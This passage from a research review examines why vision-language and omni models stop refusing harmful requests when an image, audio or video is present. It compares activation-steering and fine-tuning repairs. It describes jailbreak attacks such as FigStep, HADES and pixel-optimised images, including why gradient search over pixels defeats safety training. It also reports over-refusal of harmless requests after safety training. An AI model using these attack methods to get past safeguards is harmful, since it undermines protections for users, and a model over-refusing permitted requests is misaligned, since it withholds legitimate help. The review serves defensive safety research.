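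Applying the same direction to requests with harmless wording and a harmful image gave mixed results. On HADES, the attack success rate fell from 66.8% to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V and from 67.7% to 3.6% for InternVL-Chat, but only from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Harmful text and harmful images therefore seem to share much of the final step towards an answer. The model may not have recognised the harm in both cases, however, because it would also answer a request whose harm it missed.

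Comparing JRS-Rem with ShiftDC gives a rough test of the two accounts, because ShiftDC corrects the shift along the axis of harm. If distorted perception were the main problem, ShiftDC should restore most refusals. It lowered the HADES rate only from 84.9% to 72.9% for LLaVA-1.5, but from 71.7% to 26.5% for ShareGPT4V.

This favours Zhihua Wei and colleagues' account, but the comparison was uneven. JRS-Rem's direction came from 50 answered and 50 refused requests in HADES, the test dataset, whereas ShiftDC's came from text, with harmful examples taken from MM-SafetyBench. Zhihua Wei and colleagues excluded those HADES requests from the test. JRS-Rem also worked almost as well on HADES with directions computed from MM-SafetyBench or a third dataset, RedTeam2K, so overlap with the test set is unlikely to explain its advantage.

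### The refusal boundary in MMAligner

MMAligner tested whether the refusal mechanism a model learned on text still works when an image is present. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction from harmless text requests to harmful ones that the model had refused. They picked the layer where the two groups differed most, which was in the last third of every model. They took 20 harmless requests with images and pushed each along the direction until the model refused. They used the median push as the refusal boundary for requests with images, and found a separate boundary for text in the same way.

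To check that the direction mattered as well as the size of the push, they tested 50 other harmless requests with images, using pushes of equal size along the direction, opposite to it and at right angles to it. Pushing away from refusal produced refusals in at most 8% of cases.

| Model | Refused after push along the direction | Refused after push at right angles | Harmful text inside the boundary | Harmful image requests inside the boundary |
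|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 4 | 31.89 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 68 | 18 | 31.79 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92 | 0 | 91.56 | 42.59 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 82 | 0 | 88.99 | 51.85 |

*Percentages from Zhang and colleagues. The value of 0.01 cannot be a share of their 972 requests, since one request would be 0.10%.*

A direction learned from text can therefore trigger refusal when an image is present, but most harmful requests with images do not move far enough along that direction to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism is intact and that images shift harmful requests outside its boundary.

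This "text-derived" boundary is only partly derived from text. Its direction comes from text, but its threshold was measured separately for each medium because the push needed to cause a refusal differed. The boundary is also approximate because it is a median from 20 requests. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82.00% of the harmful text requests, but 91.56% lay inside its boundary. If both figures cover the same requests, at least 9.5% of them lay inside the boundary and still got an answer.

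Zhang and colleagues found that harmful image requests lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful text requests did. The model may have missed the harm, or it may have noticed the harm but not been inclined to refuse. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures requests along a direction from harmless requests to refused harmful ones, and either failure would leave a request short of the refused ones.

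MMAligner's repair trains the model to move harmful image requests across the boundary. Let $\delta(x)$ be a request's distance past the boundary, negative if it falls short. Training lowers

$$\lambda_{\text{lb}}\,E\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-\delta(x)}\right)\right]+\lambda_{\text{ub}}\,E\left[\max(0,\delta(x))^2\right]$$

where the averages are over harmful image requests. The first term penalises requests that fall short, and the second penalises those that go too far, which could damage the model's language. A separate objective keeps the activations of harmless image requests close to their original values.

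With 200 training pairs, the repair raised refusal rates on MM-SafetyBench from 25–61% to 99–100% across all four models. The average score on MMBench, a test of general visual ability, fell by about 1.1%. The models refused at most 3.33% of harmless image requests. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety scenarios outside the training data, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75%.

Some of the refusals may be weak, because the judge was instructed to count a bare description of the image as a refusal. In two printed examples, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT describes the picture without declining the request.

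Zhang and colleagues say that the repair reactivates a mechanism without adding safety knowledge. But it trains the model on harmful requests with images, using an objective that teaches the model to treat them differently from harmless ones, so the repair would also work if the original problem were a lack of such examples.

A comparison in the same study gives better evidence that the mechanism was intact. Zhang and colleagues froze the language model and the image encoder and trained only the connector between them. The average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38% to about 71%, so changing how images entered the language model was enough to recover many refusals. However, the connector might have learned to add a general cue to refuse, and this version's score on MMBench fell by about 10%.

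### Drift at right angles to refusal

ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and MMAligner all move activations along a direction linked to harm or refusal. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the part of the shift that lies outside the refusal direction in three open models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B.

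They computed the refusal direction $r$ from harmful text requests, subtracting the average of those that the model answered from the average of those it refused. Both groups were harmful, so this direction mixes in less of the difference between harmful and harmless requests than MMAligner's does. They then paired text requests with versions in other media that had the same meaning, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a raw drift, $g_{\text{raw}}$. Finally, they removed the part of the drift that lay along the refusal direction:

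$$g=g_{\text{raw}}-\frac{g_{\text{raw}}^{\top}r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The result, $g$, is at right angles to $r$. In the invented example, a raw drift of $(-1,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. In the real models, the drift also reflects audio, because the paired requests combined several media.

Guo and colleagues next measured how well the refusal direction separated refused from answered requests at different amounts of drift. They grouped harmful requests with similar drift and computed a silhouette coefficient from their positions along $r$. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance to requests with the same outcome and $b$ its average distance to those with the other outcome. The coefficient averages

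$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over the requests. A value near 1 means that refused and answered requests are far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. On all three models, the coefficient fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. Guo and colleagues call this safety geometry collapse.

This part of the evidence is a correlation. The amount of drift varied by medium, and image-only requests drifted furthest in MiniCPM-o, so the correlation may reflect other differences between media. The coefficient is also less reliable when a model answers nearly every request, because there are few refusals to measure.

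The intervention is more informative. Guo and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the drift from the activations:

$$h'=h-\lambda g$$

This correction does not change the request's position along the refusal direction at that layer, because $g$ is at right angles to $r$. In the example, setting $\lambda=1$ moves the request from $(3,3)$ to $(3,1)$, so the refusal coordinate stays at 3. Even so, a larger $\lambda$ generally lowered the attack success rate. Small corrections sometimes improved scores on ordinary tasks, but large ones reduced general ability, presumably because they removed useful information about the image or sound.

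The refusals returned because later layers responded to the correction. Guo and colleagues applied a small correction at earlier layers and measured how far each request then moved along the refusal direction in later layers. Harmful requests moved much more than harmless ones, and the harmful requests that the model had originally answered moved more than those it had refused.

If the model had lost all information about the harm, applying the same correction to every request should not have separated harmful requests from harmless ones in this way. Some of that information therefore seems to survive in requests that the model answers, though the model may not have been using it as a sign of harm before the correction. Guo and colleagues describe the model as recovering its ability to recognise harm, which is closer to distorted perception than to Zhihua Wei and colleagues' account.

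Their defence, ReGap, uses this movement to decide how much drift to remove. It runs each request once with a small correction of $\lambda=0.1$ and measures the movement towards refusal at one later layer. If the movement exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies a strong correction at every layer. Otherwise, it applies a weaker one. It changes the activations only while the model reads the prompt.

| Model | Image requests, Omni-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench | MMMU-Pro |
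|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 76.8 → 14.2 | 32.4 → 34.8 | 25.0 → 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 69.8 → 65.4 | 47.8 → 49.2 | 43.4 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 83.8 → 48.5 | 58.1 → 36.3 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 50.0 → 50.6 |

*Attack success rates (first two columns of results) and accuracy on general tests (last two), in per cent, before and after ReGap, from Guo and colleagues.*

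ReGap preserved general ability, but the small gains on those tests could be chance, since Guo and colleagues sampled 500 questions for most of them. Its safety gains were less consistent. Guo and colleagues calibrated ReGap on a separate part of Omni-SafetyBench, and MiniCPM-o's safety improvement nearly disappeared on MM-SafetyBench. Either the estimated drift did not fit the requests in MM-SafetyBench, or drift was not the main reason the model answered them.

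### Neurons behind refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched ten models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters each, for the individual neurons that cause a model to refuse. It defines a neuron as a single number at a given place in a given layer, so each model has about a million candidates.

The search for safety neurons began with probes trained to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. This reduced the candidates to between 1,800 and 2,300 neurons per model. The next step was to replace each candidate's activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones, and measure how far the model's probability of opening with a refusal fell. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if the fall was significantly larger than for 300 control neurons.

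Other neurons can take over when one stops working. To find any such backups, the search ran three times, each time with the neurons already found held at their average activations on harmless inputs.

With text requests, the search for safety neurons found 48 to 130 per model, an average of 88 and less than 0.01% of the total. With images, it found zero to nine. The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each paired with the same neutral question. A separate analysis of the activations found that about five directions captured safety in text, while at least 50 were needed for images.

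The contrast held for both the six late-fusion models and the four natively multimodal ones, so training on images from the start did not give the latter a compact safety mechanism for images. The comparison does not show the effect of safety data, which the researchers did not control.

A model can have a safety mechanism for images even if few neurons are found. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, none may stand out from the controls, so the paper describes visual safety as diffuse. The larger number of directions may also reflect the variety of the pictures, which covered 21 categories of harm. Pictures of weapons, self-harm and fraud look very different, even if all three should lead to the same refusal.

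The measure of refusal may also favour text. It adds up the probabilities of first words that begin stock refusals. A model asked about a picture may describe it before declining, so a neuron that causes that kind of refusal would have little effect on the first word.

### Where the findings agree and clash

Together, the four 2026 studies are good evidence that a model can still refuse when an image is present, because they used different models and methods. Zhihua Wei and colleagues restored refusals in LLaVA-1.5 by removing part of the image's effect, and Zhang and colleagues caused refusals using a direction learned from text. Guo and colleagues recovered refusals without directly pushing the model towards refusing. The neuron study showed that disabling neurons identified using text also weakens refusals when an image is present.

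The studies agree less than their similar vocabulary suggests, because each uses a different direction.

| Method | Direction runs from | To | Requests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC | Harmless | Harmful | Text |
| MMAligner | Harmless | Harmful and refused | Text |
| Guo and colleagues | Harmful and answered | Harmful and refused | Text |
| JRS-Rem | Harmful and refused | Harmful and answered | Text with images |

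Much of the disagreement over whether models recognise harm comes from testing different kinds of request. Zhihua Wei and colleagues find that harmful and harmless requests remain distinct inside the model when the harmful words are in the prompt, while Zhang and colleagues find that they lie close together when the harm has moved into the image. Both findings could be true of the same model, which could recognise harm in text without refusing and also miss harm in an image. This also fits the behavioural results for stronger models, which refused less often mainly when they had to infer the harm from a scene.

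JRS-Rem removes only the part of the shift along the jailbreak direction, while ReGap removes everything except the part along the refusal direction. These approaches seem inconsistent, but both can work if drift in earlier layers leads to the jailbreak shift in later ones. In Guo and colleagues' models, reducing drift in earlier layers moved harmful requests towards refusal in later layers. JRS-Rem may correct the later shift directly. Testing this would require applying both corrections to the same model and measuring their effects at every layer.

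Findings on whether refused and answered image requests remain separate are harder to reconcile. The two groups increasingly overlap along Guo and colleagues' direction as drift grows, but they remain fairly distinct along Zhihua Wei and colleagues' direction in the middle and later layers, even when the typed words are harmless. This may be because Guo and colleagues derived their direction from text alone, while Wei and colleagues used requests with images. If an image changes which direction best predicts refusal, the text direction would become less useful while the other kept working. Comparing the two directions in the same model would be a simple check.

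The neuron study raises a similar puzzle, because one direction can trigger refusal with images, yet safety in images seems to need at least 50 directions. Recognising harm in varied pictures may take many directions even if refusing takes only a few. Text may give the model a short, well-trained route from recognising harm to refusing, while images reach the same refusal mechanism through many weaker routes. That would also explain why models refuse text rendered in an image more reliably than scenes, because reading the words lets the model use the route it learned for text. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments traced how a picture leads to refusal.

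Scores for the older methods do not help settle the dispute, because researchers implemented them differently. Zhihua Wei and colleagues built ShiftDC from the difference between harmful and harmless text. Zhang and colleagues built it from the main direction of difference between text and image versions of the same requests. A poor result for ShiftDC in one paper may therefore be weak evidence against the idea tested under that name in another.

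### Intact mechanisms and mismatched generalisation

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a shift in activations from a lack of safety capability. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that insufficient safety training with other media does not fully explain the failures. Both accounts mostly describe mismatched generalisation at another level rather than replace it with a new explanation. If a refusal mechanism works on text but stays inactive when the same request is given as an image, the failure still fits Alexander Wei and colleagues' formal definition of mismatched generalisation.

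The internal evidence makes it unlikely that a model needs to relearn refusal from scratch for images. It also suggests that a small correction could be enough, as the results from training only the connector indicate. But it does not settle the role of safety data. If a model learned when to refuse from text alone, it would not have learned to compensate for the drift that images cause, so a lack of image examples could be why the drift was never corrected.

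The findings do not rule out competing objectives either. In the logistic model used earlier, refusal depends on $s-h$, the safety signal minus the pull to comply. A direction that separates refused from answered requests reflects this difference, so an image could move a request toward the answered side by lowering $s$ or raising $h$.

Zhihua Wei and colleagues found that the normalised shift for harmless requests stayed near zero. This is some evidence against the idea that every image pulls requests towards compliance, since such a pull should move harmless requests too. However, the normalisation may have hidden some movement. Many harmless questions depend on the picture, so removing it changes the activations a great deal. Dividing by that large change can give a small value even if the movement along the jailbreak direction is the same.

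A better test would measure recognition and compliance separately. Researchers could fit one direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, using only requests that the model answers. They could fit a second that separates harmless requests with stronger instructions to answer from those with weaker ones. If adding an image lowered the first measure, recognition would be the problem. If it raised only the second, that would support competing objectives. If neither changed and the model still stopped refusing, the most likely cause would be the link between recognising harm and refusing. Researchers would still have to intervene on both directions to show that the model uses them.

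### How far results on small open models extend

These experiments require access to a model's activations, which commercial developers rarely give. The models Zhihua Wei and colleagues tested have up to 19 billion parameters, and the largest in the neuron study has 32 billion. The image requests in the MMAligner study also reduced refusals by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, but that change may have a different internal cause.

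The age of the models tested may limit these findings more than their size does. The clearest evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing comes from LLaVA-1.5, which often answered openly harmful requests when they came with an image. Using HADES requests with a generated scene and key words in the image, Zhihua Wei and colleagues measured attack success rates without a defence of 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5, 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The JRS-Rem defence lowered the Qwen rates to between 0.9% and 2.8%. Newer models may therefore have a similar direction, but an image with openly harmful text now moves few requests far enough to get an answer.

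The contrast between text and image neurons has the broadest support, appearing in ten models from six families, including some from 2026. Two of the ten are thinking models, in which the last prompt token may come long before the decision to refuse, and the first word may begin the reasoning instead of the answer. Measurements at that point could miss harm that the model detects only while reasoning, as well as reasoning that overrides an initial tendency to refuse.

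## What safety training on text, images and other media changes

Researchers can test whether missing safety data causes the multimodal safety gap by training an open model further on data whose contents they know. If models fail only because their safety data lack harmful requests with images, adding such requests should restore refusals and adding other data should do little. Adding such requests does restore refusals, but some models have also begun refusing again after training on data without images, and others after training on data without harmful requests.

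### Refusals lost during visual instruction tuning

Developers who use late fusion often start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether visual instruction tuning weakens those refusals by comparing three vision-language models with the language models they were built on. Both models in each pair received the same typed requests without an image, so any difference came from the training.

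All three models had become more compliant. One test, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna-7B, its underlying language model. It also answered more of the harmless questions, 91.2% compared with 74.0%.

The sizes of these changes suggest a general pull to comply. The log-odds of refusal for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by about 1.2 on harmful questions and 1.3 on harmless ones. For the 13B version, both fell by about 0.6. In the logistic model used earlier, a stronger pull to comply lowers the log-odds equally for every request, whereas a weaker safety signal should lower them more for harmful questions, where the signal is strongest. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over whole test sets. MiniGPT-v2 fits less well, with falls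 of 1.9 on harmful questions and 1.3 on harmless ones, although the 1.9 is imprecise because its language model, Llama 2, had answered only six of the harmful questions.

Because this loss appeared on text, it does not explain the multimodal safety gap on its own.

### Whether images cause the loss

Zong and colleagues suspected that harmful examples in the tuning data partly explained why LLaVA answers more harmful questions than Vicuna, its language model. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe. When retrained without them, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 22.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, far more than Vicuna's 9.5%. The 13B model's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to its language model's 5.5%. Each model improved by seven or eight questions, so the difference between the two may be chance.

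A better control would train the same language model on a similar amount of harmless text alone. This could also weaken refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can make language models less safe even when the data are harmless, so images are not necessary for the loss of safety.

Fine-tuning can also make models less compliant. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly released fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen text models with their base models. The Llama versions scored about 2.6 points higher on average for avoiding excessive refusal, while the Qwen versions scored 20.1 points lower. The effect probably depends on which behaviour the training data reinforce, and visual instruction tuning almost always reinforces answering.

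Training on images may also do damage that text-only tests miss. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on a narrow set of harmful image data. A judge gave the model an average misalignment score of 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. The two tests used different questions, which could account for part of the gap, and harmful training data may have different effects from ordinary visual tuning. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can learn to behave differently when an image is present.

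### Repair with image safety data

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a safety training set, to restore refusals. It contains 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests, each with an answer, and GPT-4 wrote the text. Each of the 977 harmful images has one request, with an answer that explains the harm. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has two requests, one harmless and one harmful.

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary samples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. FigStep's success rate fell from 90.4% to zero, and the share of harmful images that the model failed to refuse fell from 72.6% to 0.2%. Adding VLGuard to the original tuning data worked about as well, though it made up only 0.3% of the total. The model also gave fewer harmful answers to typed requests, with the rate on XSTest falling from 26.5% to 6.0%. A model trained without VLGuard's privacy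 examples still refused every harmful image about privacy, so the training carried over to at least one category of harm it had not covered.

These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which favours a model trained to use such phrases. But human raters also preferred the trained model's answers to harmful requests, choosing them at least 93% of the time in a blind comparison on 30 requests from each part of VLGuard.

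Text-only safety data worked much less well than VLGuard. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing set of text-only safety examples and kept the same 5,000 ordinary samples. LLaVA then refused every plain harmful instruction in AdvBench, a text-only test. But the FigStep attack still succeeded 87.0% of the time, and the model answered 85.1% of harmful text requests that came with a harmless picture.

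The harmful words behind that last figure were typed, so a failure to recognise harm in pictures cannot explain it. VLGuard's requests may be milder than AdvBench's, but the training mix is another possible explanation. The ordinary samples came from LLaVA's visual tuning data, where most requests include images, while none of the refusal samples included one. The model could therefore have learned to refuse only when there was no picture, which would be mismatched generalisation caused partly by the experiment's own training data.

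### Text-only repair through unlearning

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that text alone can restore safety on image requests. Their method, textual unlearning, makes harmful answers less probable as well as making refusals more probable. Training lowers the quantity

$$-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}}+\ell_{\text{refuse}}+\ell_{\text{keep}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. It has a minus sign in front of it in the loss, so training lowers the probability of that answer. The term $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is the negative log-probability of a refusal to the same prompt. The last term, $\ell_{\text{keep}}$, is the KL divergence between the original and the new model's answers to harmless prompts, which keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original.

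Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the language model inside LLaVA, using text prompts, and left the image encoder and the connector unchanged. They then tested the full model on Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs optimised images with generic text. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as scored by Llama Guard, fell from 75.7% to 7.5%. On miniJailBreakV, a second set of image and text attacks, it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%.

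Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with FigStep images, which lowered the Jailbreak in Pieces rate only to 28.5%. FigStep is a small set of rendered text, while the text data covered a wider range of harms, so this result does not show that text is better training data than images. When they used a more diverse set of image attacks for supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate refusals, the rate fell to 7.9%. They conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include images, and these results support that conclusion.

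The side effects of textual unlearning are less clear. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy on ordinary image questions, but the average reward-model score for its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.49 to 0.31. The main results don't include how often the model refuses harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model being more cautious about any sensitive topic.

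The training method may partly explain why Chakraborty and colleagues' results conflict with Zong and colleagues' failed text-only repair. Given the same FigStep images, unlearning lowered the Jailbreak in Pieces rate to 28.5%, compared with 61.1% for supervised training. The harmless data may matter too. Chakraborty and colleagues used text for both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so their model had no chance to learn to associate images with answering. Repeating Zong and colleagues' supervised training on the text safety set with text-only harmless samples would help test this explanation. They used such samples with VLGuard, where they worked well, but not with the text safety set.

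### Repair without harmful requests

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training needs harmful data. They first altered VLGuard in separate runs, replacing its images with random harmless ones, dropping its helpful answers, or reducing its explanations to one stock refusal. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench stayed below 3% for all four models. The harmful images did matter in one case, where LLaVA-NeXT trained with the random images still answered 38.4% of FigStep requests.

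They then trained models on data that contained no harmful requests. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with a stock refusal, and added 5,000 ordinary samples. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep.

| Safety data for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Includes images | Includes harmful requests | Test | Attack success rate |
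|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Yes | Yes | FigStep | 90.4 → 0.0 |
| Text safety set | No | Yes | FigStep | 90.4 → 87.0 |
| Text, unlearning | No | Yes | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7 → 7.5 |
| FigStep, unlearning | Yes | Yes | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7 → 28.5 |
| FigStep, supervised | Yes | Yes | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7 → 61.1 |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | Yes | No | FigStep | 100.0 → 0.2 |

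*Rates in per cent, before and after training. The first two rows are from Zong and colleagues, the next three from Chakraborty and colleagues and the last from Yanbo Wang and colleagues. Methods of scoring differ.*

Refusals made up 28.6% of the training samples. After training, the model refused over 94% of MM-SafetyBench requests but only 0.1% of questions from its original tuning data. If it had learned to refuse at random, it should have refused about 28.6% of both. Yanbo Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already tell harmful image requests from harmless ones. In their view, visual tuning had given it a "compliance bias", a habit of answering every request that includes an image.

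Among training experiments, this result best supports the competing-objectives explanation. Refusals of harmless medical questions don't show the model which requests are harmful, so training on them should not improve its recognition of harm or teach it that harmful requests should be refused. It can make the model more likely to refuse requests that include an image. The effect was also largely confined to images, since refusals of XSTest's harmful typed questions rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%.

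However, the model may have learned to refuse requests that looked unusual, because FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use set wording that differs from ordinary questions about pictures. Its compliance with harmless requests in MMInstruct, another set of image instructions, fell from 100% to 88.4%. Yanbo Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because many of the medical questions asked for image descriptions. Harmless requests in FigStep's format would be a useful control, but the main results do not include any.

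Harmful examples also matter when refusals are rare in the training data. Yanbo Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's full visual instruction tuning with added refusals of harmless medical questions, equal to 2% or 5% of the original data. FigStep still succeeded more than 99% of the time, and MM-SafetyBench about 60%. Zong and colleagues instead used VLGuard, which includes refusals of harmful requests. It made up only 0.3% of the same kind of training mix and reduced FigStep's success rate to zero.

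These experiments count against a pure data-coverage explanation, in which a model fails only because it was never trained on refusals of harmful image requests. Textual unlearning restored refusals without images, and training on medical refusals restored them without harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' partial repair of the connector, described earlier, also suggests that much of the refusal mechanism was already present. But the training data may still be at fault in a broader sense, since the lack of refusals in visual tuning data would also create the tendency to answer.

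### From images to audio and video

If safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in general, training on images should help with other media too. Guo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model from their study of drift. They trained one copy on 1,000 samples from VLGuard and another on 1,000 from SPA-VL. SPA-VL has over 100,000 questions about images, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

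| Harmful requests | Original model | VLGuard | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.1 | 34.1 | 63.2 |
| Audio | 56.6 | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| Audio and text | 48.8 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| Omni-modal | 43.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Video | 65.6 | 72.8 | 88.6 |

*Attack success rates in per cent on Omni-SafetyBench, from Guo and colleagues. The figure for images is an average over several formats.*

Training on images made the model safer with audio but less safe with video. Similarity between the media doesn't easily explain this, since video is made of images and should have benefited more than audio. The improvement with audio suggests that VLGuard made the model more likely to refuse in general, but that something about the video requests outweighed this effect. Guo and colleagues' correction of the model's activations lowered the video rate to 34.0% without any training, so the model was still able to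 refuse many of these requests.

The scoring makes the increases for video less certain. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model understood the request and did not refuse. Their SPA-VL training favoured informative safe answers over plain refusals, so a safe answer could count as a successful attack. This could inflate every figure in the SPA-VL column, yet only the one for video rose. Training may also have changed how many requests the model understood, and a model that understands more harmful videos has more opportunities to answer them. After VLGuard training, its accuracy on OmniBench, a general test with images and sound, rose from 32.4% to 45.6%.

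With about 500 video requests, the 23-point increase after SPA-VL is too large to be sampling error. The 7-point increase after VLGuard is less certain, especially since both results come from one small model and a small sample of each training set. The results show that safety on images does not guarantee safety on video, but they do not show that image training usually makes models less safe on video.

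The results from LLaVA may not apply directly to models trained on text and images from the start, because these models have no earlier text-only version whose refusals visual instruction tuning could weaken. To isolate the effect of safety data, researchers could take such a model before any safety training and train copies of it on the same refusal examples, presented as text, images or a mixture. Each copy would need the same number of examples, range of harms and ordinary data. A copy whose ordinary data always paired answers with images could learn to refuse only text.

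### Over-refusal and the choice of training method

When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. With 5,000 ordinary samples added to the training data, the share fell only modestly, to 80.8%, which was still higher than the original Vicuna's 74.0%.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the same kind of training made InternVL2-8B overly defensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA's better result to ordinary samples that matched LLaVA's original training data. According to Shayegani and colleagues, Rong and colleagues measured a much larger effect in 2026. After VLGuard training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 95.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 21.0%.

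Shayegani and colleagues report a smaller rise in over-refusal after training on their own safety data, which included answers in words and in coordinates. The training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for directly harmful requests from 78.0% to 92.9% when it answered in words, and from 9.7% to 96.5% when it answered in coordinates. A model can therefore become much safer without refusing most harmless requests.

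*Compositional Unalignment* compares two training methods on safety and over-refusal. Its safety test, SIUO, uses images and texts that are harmful only in combination. For the simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, Lee, Shu and Xiong chose 700 photographs and had a model write a harmless and a harmful request for each. In the resulting 1,400 training pairs, the harmless requests received helpful answers and the harmful ones received refusals.

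The other method was Pragma-VL, a pipeline that ends with reinforcement learning. Its reward model scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then combines the two scores with weights that depend on the request. The developers trained the reward model on about 123,000 annotated items and used 20,000 of them for reinforcement learning.

Supervised training produced more safe answers and less over-refusal than Pragma-VL on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 26.3% safe answers with 0.2% over-refusal. Supervised training raised these to 69.5% and 7.0%, while Pragma-VL raised them to 61.1% and 42.3%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, supervised training produced 73.7% safe answers with 6.3% over-refusal, compared with 68.9% and 25.0% for Pragma-VL.

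Supervised training beat Pragma-VL on both safety and helpfulness, which could not have happened if the trade-off between them were fixed. Goel and colleagues similarly argue, from experiments on text models, that the trade-off comes from training objectives that do not adapt to risk. The comparison with Pragma-VL does not rule out competing objectives as an explanation of jailbreaks, because that explanation does not require a fixed trade-off and the comparison did not vary the pressure to answer.

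The comparison also does not show that reinforcement learning itself caused the over-refusal. The two methods used different amounts of data for different purposes, and only the supervised set was designed for combined harm. Lee, Shu and Xiong do not claim that either method is better. They counted refusals by looking for certain phrases, which may also penalise Pragma-VL more if its answers more often combine help with cautious advice.

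When Yanbo Wang and colleagues removed VLGuard's harmless requests and kept the 5,000 ordinary samples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance with XSTest's harmless questions barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.8%. This suggests that pairing harmless and harmful requests about the same photograph doesn't explain why supervised training causes little over-refusal on text. XSTest is text-only, so the pairing could still matter for images.

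Adding a KL penalty to Pragma-VL's reinforcement learning also changed little, giving 59.9% safe answers and 41.0% over-refusal on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The penalty keeps the model close to its state before reinforcement learning, so the over-refusal may already have been present after the earlier supervised stage. Measuring over-refusal after each stage would show where it began. Training with both methods on the same 1,400 pairs would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

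## Images optimised to break safety training

To make an optimised image, an algorithm adjusts the pixels until the model produces a chosen kind of output. The result may look like noise or an ordinary photograph. When other photographs or pictures of words get past a model's refusals, a person can usually see what they contain. In 2023, researchers showed that optimised images could undo the safety training of the open models they attacked. In later tests, an image optimised against one model rarely worked on another. Neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation explains this well.

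### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Pixel values can be changed in small steps, which makes searching easier because the probability of the output also changes by small amounts. Someone with the model's weights can calculate how every pixel affects that probability and adjust all the pixels together. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so calculations based on small changes predict its effect poorly.

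An image also gives an attacker more to adjust than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in MiniGPT-4, where an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. Such an image has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible forms, while a text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10^{128}$. The larger space probably contains more images that work, which helps the attacker because the search is guided, though it would not help a blind search.

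Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much this extra control matters. Fort changed the activations of text-only models directly, much as image embeddings enter a vision-language model, and counted how many output tokens the change could dictate exactly. The predicted number for each input token under the attacker's control is

$$\kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}$$

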